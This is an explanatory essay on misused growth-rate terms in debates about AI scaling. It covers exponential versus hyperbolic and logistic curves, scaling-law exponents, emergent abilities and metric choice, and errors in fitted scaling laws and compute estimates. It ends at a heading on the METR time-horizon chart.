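# Misused growth-rate language in arguments about AI scaling and takeoff

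## What the growth words mean

People who write about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) borrow a few words from the mathematics of growth, chiefly exponential, superlinear, discontinuous and explosive. These words have exact meanings, and a forecast can depend on which one applies, because curves with different names may nearly match now and differ by a factor of ten two years later. In ordinary use, people often apply the words loosely. Leath (2026) opened the ABC News report *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* with the words "AI has advanced at an exponential pace", and named neither a quantity nor a rate.

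The claim that AI progress is exponential could mean that AI is improving fast. It could also mean that some measure of AI multiplies by the same factor every year, which is the mathematical meaning and applies whether the factor is 10 or 1.02. Or it could mean that progress is speeding up, with a bigger percentage gain this year than last. One of these claims can be true when the others are false. For example, a firm whose sales grew 300% last year and 200% this year is growing very fast, but its growth rate is falling, so its growth is slower than exponential.

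The loose sense of "exponential" is accepted English. Merriam-Webster's *Can 'Exponential' Mean 'Lots'?* defines it as "characterized by or being an extremely rapid increase", next to the mathematical senses, and answers annoyed mathematicians by noting that "calculus" and "angle" also have technical and everyday meanings without causing trouble. That defence works when the context shows which sense is meant, as in "political calculus", which nobody takes to involve integrals. In a sentence about AI progress, the context doesn't show this, because people do plot AI progress and fit curves to it.

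The ambiguity can even reverse a message. Dwarkesh's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* takes its title from a remark by the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, but a reader who knows the mathematics would probably take the title to mean that growth is about to level off. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), the exponential growth is itself the "warning sign", which makes sense only if the word means fast, since a savings account also grows exponentially.

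### One equation for most of the shapes

A single equation produces most of the curves that matter here. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, it is a common starting point for models of AI systems that help to build better AI systems:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the quantity of interest, dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, k is a positive constant, and r sets how strongly the present size of A feeds back into further gains. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, meaning the gain per year as a share of current size:

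growth rate = kA^(r−1)

The names follow from this second line. When r is exactly 1, A drops out and the growth rate stays at k, which is exponential growth. When r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A gets larger. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A gets larger. This is superexponential growth, and A eventually overtakes every exponential.

| r | Name | How A depends on time t | Growth rate as A rises |
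|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | like t | falls |
| 1/2 | Quadratic, a kind of polynomial growth | like t² | falls |
| 1 | Exponential | like e^(kt) | stays constant |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | like 1/(t* − t) | rises |
| 3 | Hyperbolic | like 1/√(t* − t) | rises |

Values of r between 0 and 1 give growth faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential, and negative values give growth slower than a straight line. Growth is exponential only at r = 1, with slower growth below it and faster growth above it, which is why economists call this case a knife-edge. Data can never show that r is exactly 1. For example, r = 0.999 gives a polynomial of degree 1,000, which is only about 5% behind the exponential by the time the exponential has grown 22,000-fold. Measurement can establish at most that the growth rate has not changed detectably over some range, which is usually all a forecaster needs.

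The symbol t* in the hyperbolic rows is a date. If r exceeds 1 and the equation holds long enough, A reaches infinity at that date. The reasoning is short. To climb a small step dA takes a time of dA/(kA^r), and because A^r grows quickly, each further step takes less time than the one before. Adding up the times for all the steps from the starting value A0 to infinity gives a finite total:

t* = A0^(1−r) / (k(r−1))

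When r is 1 or below, the steps do not shorten fast enough for their total time to be finite, so A eventually passes every level, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. Singular growth is growth that would reach infinity at a finite date, and hyperbolic growth is its best-known kind. In this equation all superexponential growth is also singular, but other equations give superexponential growth that never reaches infinity.

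*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that an infinite quantity is no reason to reject a model, because the people who build such models expect them to stop matching reality some time before t*. Exponential models also stop fitting eventually. Bacteria double on schedule until they run short of food, and biologists still use the exponential for the period in which it works. A hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of A, because so much of the growth comes late.

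A shortage of food, or any other limit, calls for an extra term that starts small and ends up dominating. The standard version is the logistic equation, in which K is the ceiling:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The solution to the logistic equation is an S-curve. The yearly gain is largest when A is halfway to the ceiling, and then shrinks towards zero. The growth rate falls from the start, but at first by too little to notice. Suppose A starts at 1, k is 0.5 per year and the ceiling is 100. After one year the logistic curve is at 1.64 and the exponential is at 1.65. After ten years they are at 60 and 148, and after twenty they are at just under 100 and about 22,000.

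### Why early data barely separate the curves

The same starting values, A0 = 1 and k = 0.5 per year, show how the other shapes part. All three curves in the table below begin with a growth rate of 50% a year. (Because the gains compound continuously, the exponential curve is up by 65% after a full year.)

| Years elapsed | r = 0.5 (quadratic) | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
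| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4.0 |
| 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 20 |

After six months, the highest of the three curves is about 5% above the lowest, and a modest measurement error would hide the difference. At 1.9 years, the hyperbolic curve is growing at 1,000% a year and is a few weeks from t*, the time when it becomes infinite, which is exactly two years. The quadratic and exponential curves are still close together.

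A forecaster who knew k could tell the two curves apart at one year, when the hyperbola is at 2.0 and the exponential is at 1.65. In practice the forecaster has to estimate k from the data, and an exponential with a somewhat higher growth rate also starts at 1 and reaches 2 after a year. At 1.9 years that exponential is at 3.7, while the hyperbola is at 20.

Doubling times show the difference more plainly than levels do. The exponential curve doubles every 1.39 years. The quadratic takes 1.66 years for its first doubling, 2.34 for its second and 3.31 for its third. The hyperbolic curve takes a year, then six months, then three months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit inside two years. But it takes several doublings to see doubling times change, and a short record may contain only one or two.

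Epidemiologists have studied this problem with the same equation. In *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, Chowell and Viboud (2016) simulated outbreaks with exponents slightly below 1, between 0.9 and 0.96, starting from one case with k at 0.4 per day. For an exponent of 0.96, they fitted an exponential to the first three generations of infection (15 days) and projected it over the next three. The projections soon overshot the simulated case counts. Under their closed-form solution, an exponent of 0.96 gives 6.8 cumulative cases on day 5, compared with 7.4 for a true exponential. On day 30 the figures are about 18,000 and 163,000.

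When Chowell and Viboud extended the fitting window from three generations to five, the growth rate from their exponential fit moved further from the true rate, while the estimate from a model with a free exponent moved closer to it. In that model, an exponent of 1 gives exponential growth, and an exponent of 0.5 gives quadratic growth in total cases. Real outbreaks are supposedly the textbook case of exponential growth, but their exponents vary a good deal. Estimates are above 0.85 for the 1918 influenza in San Francisco, around 0.5 for HIV/AIDS in Japan, and from about 0.1 to nearly 1 across districts of West Africa hit by Ebola.

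### Speed, change of speed, and jumps

How fast something is growing today is one question, and whether its growth rate is rising, steady or falling is another. "Exponential" answers only the question about change. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, list the belief that exponential growth is always very fast among three popular misconceptions, along with the ideas that all growth is either linear or exponential and that growing without bound is what makes a curve exponential. (A straight line grows without bound as well.)

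An economy that grows 2% a year is growing exponentially. The rule of 72, which Schonger and Sele recommend, divides 72 by the percentage growth rate to get the approximate doubling time, here 36 years. If this economy and the quadratic curve from the table both start at 1, the quadratic reaches 12 after ten years and the economy reaches 1.22. After a century they reach 676 and about 7. The exponential must eventually overtake the quadratic, but that takes about 485 years, so the quadratic matters more within a human lifetime.

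The quadratic is also superlinear in time, since well after the start, doubling the elapsed time roughly quadruples the quantity. It is still not exponential, because its growth rate keeps falling and drops below 2% within a century. Naming the input matters even more for "superlinear" than for "exponential", because the same process can correctly be called both superlinear and sublinear. In the equation for this curve, with r at 0.5, the yearly gain rises less than proportionally with A, so the feedback is sublinear in A even though A is superlinear in time.

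A discontinuity, in the forecasting sense, is a jump well above what the past trend predicted. None of the curves so far contains one, since even the hyperbola passes through every value on its way up. A quantity can also jump without growing quickly before or after. For example, it could grow 2% a year, gain 50% in a week and go back to 2% a year. Conversely, smooth growth can look like a series of jumps if it is measured too rarely. If some ability doubled smoothly every three months and a company released one model a year, each release would have 16 times the ability of the last.

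Meyer (2025) concludes in *Exponentially bad phrasing* that "exponentially higher" is meaningless, because anything is exponentially higher than anything. Any two positive values at different dates fit an exponential curve, a straight line and a hyperbola. Sales of 100 followed by sales of 101, for example, fit an exponential perfectly. Saying anything about the shape of the growth takes at least three points, and usually many more. "This model is exponentially better than the previous one" can therefore only mean that it is much better.

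Even when a statement about growth is correct, how well people understand it depends on whether it gives a growth rate or a doubling time. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 people, nearly all of them students in non-technical subjects at Swiss universities, to estimate by intuition how many cases a disease would reach in 30 days, starting from 974. The correct answer was about a million. The median estimate was 15,000 among those told that cases grew 26% a day, and 256,000 among those told that cases doubled every three days. The growth-rate group did even worse when asked how many infections a country would avoid by cutting growth from 26% to 9% a day. Their median answer was 8,600, and the correct answer was about 986,000. Most participants also expected other people to underestimate such growth, so being aware of the bias did not eliminate it.

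### Logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic vertical axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications rather than the equal additions of an ordinary axis, so going from 1 to 10 takes as much height as going from 10 to 100. If time is on an ordinary horizontal axis, exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A superexponential curve bends upward, linear and polynomial growth bend downward, and a logistic curve runs nearly straight and then flattens. Chowell and Viboud use this as a visual test for outbreaks, in which a straight line over several generations of infection suggests exponential growth and a downward bend suggests slower growth.

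When both axes are logarithmic, a different family of curves, the power laws, appears as straight lines. In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, and the slope of the line is that power. Readers therefore can't tell what kind of relationship a straight line shows without checking both axes.

Ordinary linear axes also mislead, because they make every exponential seem to take off at some point, even though its growth rate never changes. A quantity growing 2% a year grows about 20,000-fold over five centuries, but after four centuries its line has reached only 14% of its final height, so the chart seems to show a long calm and then an explosion. The position of the bend depends on where the chart ends. If the chart ends at year 250, the same bend appears well before year 250. A quantity that doubles every year produces an identical curve in a little over 14 years, and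 without labels nobody could tell the two charts apart.

Logarithmic axes remove this illusion, but they make large errors look small. On an axis that runs from 1 to a million, a factor of two takes up a twentieth of the height. Points at half or double the fitted value will look close to the line, and a forecast read off the end of that line will carry the same error.

### Exponential in what, and measured how

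People use "exponential" for relations other than growth over time. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that scaling laws, the fitted relations between the resources spent on training an AI model and how well it performs, "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Read literally, this means that each added unit of computing power multiplies ability by a fixed factor, which would be extraordinary. Suppose ability doubles with each added unit, and computing power itself doubles every year, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and 8. Ability then goes from 2 to 4, 16 and 256, which is superexponential in time. If instead each doubling of computing power added a fixed amount of ability, ability would rise in a straight line over the same four years. Amodei may well have meant only the much weaker claim that ability keeps improving as computing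 power steadily multiplies.

Doubters also misuse the word "exponential". In *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress*, Lagerkvist correctly notes that progress in surges is non-linear but not necessarily exponential, since many other functions would fit. He then argues that language models cannot be improving exponentially with training data, because a single additional text would then improve them significantly, which he considers absurd. This wrongly assumes that exponential growth must be fast. If performance doubled with every extra trillion words, one more text of a thousand words would raise it by less than one part in a billion. His other claim, that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, is empirical and does not depend on this argument.

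The unit on the vertical axis matters as much as the input on the horizontal one. In chess, for example, the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1, so Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that papers have described chess programs as improving only linearly because their Elo ratings rose in a roughly straight line, even though the same data show that their odds of beating a fixed opponent improved exponentially.

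Suppose a game-playing program starts level with an opponent that never changes, and gains 50 Elo points a year. Its rating rises in a straight line. Its odds of winning grow by a third every year, doubling about every 2.4 years, and reach 10 to 1 after eight years and 100 to 1 after sixteen. Its expected share of the points follows the upper half of a logistic curve, rising from 50% to 91% after eight years and 99% after sixteen. The same games therefore support the headline "steady progress" if we measure the rating, "exponential progress" if we measure the odds, and "progress is levelling off" if we measure the share of points.

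Few people dispute how to count dollars of revenue or numbers of chips, so whether these grow exponentially is an empirical question. But people might agree completely on which of two AI systems is more capable and still have no agreed way to put a number on the gap. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that progress could then show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another. Anyone who claims that AI ability is growing exponentially should therefore name the unit and explain why they chose it over its logarithm, on which the same growth would be linear.

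Whether a quantity reaches infinity depends less on the unit, but the unit can still matter. If A goes to infinity on a certain date, so does the logarithm of A. But a unit with a ceiling, such as the share of tasks a system gets right, stays finite even when a related unit goes to infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system fails on 10% of its tasks and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. Its success rate rises in a straight line from 90% to 100% over ten months, while the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 20 after five months, 100 after nine, and 1,000 three days before the end. This second curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on the day the system stops making mistakes.

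## Scaling laws: diminishing returns and sudden abilities

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that link training resources to performance. Some people conclude from them that AI progress must stall, because each further gain takes far more resources than the last. Others point to abilities that seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough. The two groups often look at the same models and differ mostly in which output they measure.

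The best-studied output is pretraining loss. A language model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well a model compresses text before a second stage of training teaches it to solve problems and write code. The main input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training.

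### A power law with a floor

The usual formula is

L = E + aC^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and α are positive constants that researchers fit to data. E is the lowest possible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The rest of the loss, L − E, is removable and follows a power law.

Multiplying compute by k multiplies the removable part of the loss by k^(−α), so halving that part requires k = 2^(1/α). If α is 0.05, k is 2^20, which means twenty doublings, or about a million times as much compute. Each doubling removes only 3.4% of the removable loss that remains.

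The value 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020). Its formula has no floor, so the whole loss counts as removable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, DeepMind, 2022), best known for its model Chinchilla, includes a floor and estimates it at 1.69. Its fit implies an α of about 0.15 for compute, so halving the removable part of the loss takes about 90 times the compute, rather than the million times implied by 0.05.

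### Exponentially more input, for which output?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord makes the best-known case that the returns to scaling are poor. Ord begins with a chart that OpenAI released with its o1 model. Accuracy on a set of hard high-school mathematics problems rises in a straight line, but compute is on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by the same factor. Linear gains in accuracy really did take exponentially more compute, and Ord notes that computer scientists usually see this kind of scaling as a sign of brute force.

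For loss, Ord makes a weaker claim, which people often leave out when they repeat the argument. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and finds that the required compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy, which is polynomial growth, not exponential. Doubling accuracy from 1 to 2 therefore takes about a million times the compute, and doubling it again from 2 to 4 takes another factor of about a million. If growth were exponential and the first doubling took the same factor of a million, the second would take a factor of a trillion.

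A 20th power is still very steep. In the 2020 data, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that a second halving would take another millionfold increase, and that a third would probably be "game over".

How bad this sounds depends partly on the unit, because loss is itself a logarithm. Its exponential, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, perplexity falls from about 400 to 20. The floor, E, matters more than the unit. If E is 1.69, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 3, since a perfect predictor would still score 1.69. A floor also makes the curve for total loss bend away from a power law. Ord observes this bend in the Chinchilla curve and reads it as even worse scaling. He is correct for one over the total loss, but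 the loss above the floor shrinks faster in the Chinchilla fit than in the 2020 fit.

Returns look different again when measured by benchmark scores. The newsletter Understanding AI lists results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%: 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. By Ord's estimates, compute rose roughly 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The first increase came with a gain of 11.5 points and the second with 42.5, so returns increased on this measure. They then fell sharply, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and nobody can honestly score much above 93%.

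A model can also become more capable with no change in its pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can produce such gains. A scaling law for pretraining loss therefore can't establish by itself that capability has stopped rising.

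### Why diminishing returns need not mean a stall

Diminishing returns relate output to input, while a stall concerns output over time. Getting from one to the other requires an assumption about how the input grows. If compute grows exponentially at a rate g from a starting value C0, the formula becomes

L − E = aC0^(−α) × e^(−αgt)

The removable loss then shrinks by the same percentage every year, about 7% if α is 0.05 and compute quadruples yearly. In the o1 case, if compute doubles at regular intervals, accuracy rises in a straight line over time until it nears 100%.

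Ord cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute has quadrupled every year while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Together they multiply "effective compute" by about 12 a year. The time it takes to halve the removable loss then depends heavily on the exponent:

| Fitted α | Compute needed to halve removable loss | Time at 4× a year | Time at 12× a year |
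|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (2020 fit) | about 1,000,000× | 10 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.15 (Chinchilla fit) | about 90× | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |

So it doesn't follow that progress must stall, only that gains from scaling will slow down if compute stops growing exponentially. The slowdown could be drastic. If a developer's compute rose each year by a fixed amount equal to its starting level, the first doubling would take one year, the second two, the third four, and the twentieth more than 500,000.

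Exponential growth in compute has to end at some point. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it kept quadrupling each year, Anthropic's yearly spending would exceed the current output of the world economy within six years. The industry as a whole is growing more slowly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A good argument for a stall would therefore be about chips, electricity and money, and would give a date, which can't be derived from the exponent alone.

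### What algorithmic gains add

Ord objects that better algorithms don't improve the scaling relation itself. If quality required exponentially more compute before a year of algorithmic progress, it still does afterwards, only with a lower constant in front. An algorithm that makes each operation as effective as three replaces C with 3C in the formula, which shifts the line on a log-log chart without changing its slope. This is right, but a constant that improves threefold every year is a second exponential input, and over ten years it would multiply effective compute by about 59,000. For a forecast of progress over time, it matters as much as equal growth in hardware.

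Some algorithms also improve the slope. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In one invented example, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOPs and by 4 at 10^25. If that gain followed a power law, it would raise an α of 0.05 to about 0.056, and halving the removable loss would take about 260,000 times the compute instead of a million. Returns would still diminish, but less steeply.

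Measured gains also depend on scale and on whether better data counts as algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOPs, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year, well below the threefold estimate Ord uses. But Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less in large models, and that the main value of many design changes was to make very large training runs possible.

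Ord concludes, more mildly than the slogan, that progress over time has been impressive, that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", and that there was a lot of room to increase spending. Ord adds that economic value may rise much faster than the technical measures do, which would justify even steep costs. A reader who summarises the series in *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* nevertheless reads the essay as predicting that progress will soon stall unless something new appears, such as models that speed up AI research. The same reader offers one of the better replies, in a comment on the compute a model uses while answering. A $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't, in which case logarithmic returns on an average score would be a poor measure of what the extra money buys.

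Forecasts that extrapolated from compute alone have underestimated progress. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported predictions that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the share of AI-written programs that pass their tests from about 65% to 75%, that a billion dollars would raise it to about 80%, and that a trillion would raise it to only 90%. Record pass rates had already exceeded those predictions when CSET wrote, because people had found better ways to use existing models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Even pretraining loss has departed from what steady scaling would suggest. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), OpenAI's has fallen about seven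 times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Ord's critics defend scaling against the charge that it delivers too little, while other researchers have worried that it delivers abilities without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

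"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots test scores against training compute for five families of models (GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM). On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, and then did much better. LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23 FLOPs. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla models of every size stayed at chance, and only the largest PaLM model, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, clearly beat guessing.

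"Suddenly" here means over a modest multiple of compute, not over a short time. Each model family also has only a few sizes, so a fairly steep but smooth rise can look like a step.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of metric creates most of these sudden jumps in ability. Under exact-match scoring, an answer with one wrong digit gets no credit, so steady improvement in the accuracy of each digit shows up late, as a sudden rise in the score.

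The arithmetic is easiest to see with a longer task. Suppose that a task has 20 steps, that the model must get every step right, and that errors are independent. A model that succeeds on 90% of steps completes the whole task 12% of the time, because 0.90^20 is 0.12. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. If the failure rate per step halves with every tenfold increase in compute, which is a smooth power law, the scores look like this:

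| Compute (first model = 1) | Failures per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 1.25% | 78% |

On a benchmark of 500 such tasks, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second would succeed at about six. On a chart, the ability would seem to appear suddenly around the third model, even though the failure rate and the logarithm of the success rate both change smoothly.

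Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea in three ways. First, they gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, and the jump disappeared when they replaced exact match with a measure of how many tokens in the answer were wrong. A larger set of test questions also showed that small models got answers exactly right more often than chance would allow. Second, in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics: exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which rewards a model for putting more probability on the right option, the jumps disappeared. Third, they deliberately produced apparent emergent abilities in image-processing networks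 by scoring them with all-or-nothing metrics.

The second test is weaker evidence than the other two because the type of metric is correlated with the type of task. People choose exact match for tasks in which a partly right answer has little value. But rescoring the same outputs holds the task fixed, and in that case the metric clearly made the difference.

### What a change of metric does not explain away

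Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2022. They noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, but thought this explanation incomplete because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly correct. The rescored LaMDA results resolve this concern for some tasks, though later experiments suggest that they don't resolve it for all.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on the same data and tested them throughout training. On several benchmarks, including MMLU, all three sizes did no better than guessing until pretraining loss had fallen to about 2.2, then improved. The threshold remained when the team scored multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, so the choice of metric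 cannot fully explain the sudden improvement on these tasks.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) present evidence for both sides in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They let small models attempt each problem a huge number of times so they could detect success rates as low as one in many thousands. Much of what had looked like flat performance was measurable improvement, and they predicted the coding score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model very accurately before training it. But on some tasks, performance rose faster than any standard scaling law allows.

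A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out real jumps, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in 100,000, and a model abruptly learns to add, so its loss on those tokens drops from 2 to 0. The overall loss falls by 0.00002, too little to notice on a chart. If a benchmark score jumps while the loss falls smoothly, a harsh metric may be exaggerating a gradual change, or the average may be hiding an abrupt one. Finding out which requires a finer measure of the skill.

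The dispute over metrics also does little to reduce the practical worry. Wei replied in a 2023 blog post, *Common Arguments Regarding Emergent Abilities*, that people often care about exact match, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. The same goes for a program that almost runs or a 20-step cyberattack that fails at step 19. If the attack's chance of success goes from 1% to 36% with a hundredfold increase in compute, defenders face a new threat even though the failure rate per step fell smoothly.

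Smooth scaling gives defenders a chance to predict abilities, provided that someone measures the right quantity beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company successfully predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of coding problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It did so by extrapolating the average logarithm of the pass rate rather than the rate itself. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump in ability appear at a smaller scale. In some cases, they could then predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a factor of four gives about seven months' notice.

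Both methods need a known task with a test. Knowing the loss alone has not been enough to predict abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark, made when OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss. This supports the claim that abilities are unpredictable better than the shape of any one benchmark curve does.

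### When the fit itself is wrong

All of these arguments depend on the fitted numbers being right, and those numbers have changed a good deal. The 2020 and 2022 papers gave different answers about how to divide additional compute (C) between a larger model (measured in parameters, N) and more training text (measured in tokens, D). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that N should grow as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, so a developer with 100 times the compute would make the model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow roughly as C^0.5, which means about tenfold each for the same increase in compute.

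DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, but it scored 67.5% on MMLU against Gopher's 60%. Developers who had followed the 2020 exponents had been building models too large for their data.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the discrepancy on how the 2020 team lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). Two later papers give other causes. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result, then turned it into the 2022 one by counting the compute used by the model's last layer, shortening a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and tuning the training settings separately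 for each size. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the gap to the 2020 team leaving out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. In both accounts, errors that mattered mainly at small scale changed the slope of the fitted line, and extrapolating over several orders of magnitude magnified them.

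The Chinchilla paper had a fitting error of its own. One of its three methods used the formula

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where A and B are further constants. Since compute is roughly 6ND, the best division of a budget makes the removable loss fall with compute at an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), which is the 0.15 in the table above. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, recovered the data points from a figure in the paper and fitted the formula again. They could not reproduce the published values, which fitted the recovered data poorly and disagreed with the paper's other two methods. The reported confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. The Chinchilla team traced the problem to an optimisation routine that had stopped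 too early.

The corrected fit has exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37 and a floor of 1.82. It supports the paper's main advice, to scale model and data about equally, better than the original fit did. But it raises the exponent for compute to about 0.18, so halving the removable loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of about 90. Anyone who quotes "a million times" is relying on a formula without a floor.

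Even a perfect formula gives wrong answers if the compute figures are wrong, and developers usually keep those figures secret. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-author of the 2020 scaling paper and a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same point that day and credited much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

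Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, explained what might have gone wrong with one of them in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOPs, partly by working backwards from what it costs to serve them. The guess depended on the chips' number format, how much of their capacity the company used, and how many tokens it trained on per parameter. Nesov now thinks all three assumptions were off, and has also cut the estimated number of chips from 50,000 to 25,000. Because the assumptions multiply, two twofold errors can put the total off by a factor of four. Nesov also points out that a claim about "most" models allows for Anthropic's largest ones to have taken more than 10^26 FLOPs.

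If every compute estimate were too high by the same factor, the fitted exponent would not change, because the line would shift sideways on a logarithmic axis. The exponent is distorted when recent estimates are further off than old ones. Ord's figure for GPT-4, released in early 2023, is 2 × 10^25 FLOPs. If training compute had kept growing fourfold a year, a frontier model in early 2026 would have taken about 1.3 × 10^27, more than twelve times the level that most of that year's Claude models stayed below. An analyst who assumed the trend had continued would have credited computing power with gains that came from algorithms. For instance, if the compute figure for the latest model is four times too high and the figure from three years earlier is right, an apparent threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is really nearly fivefold.

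## The METR time-horizon chart: what is growing exponentially

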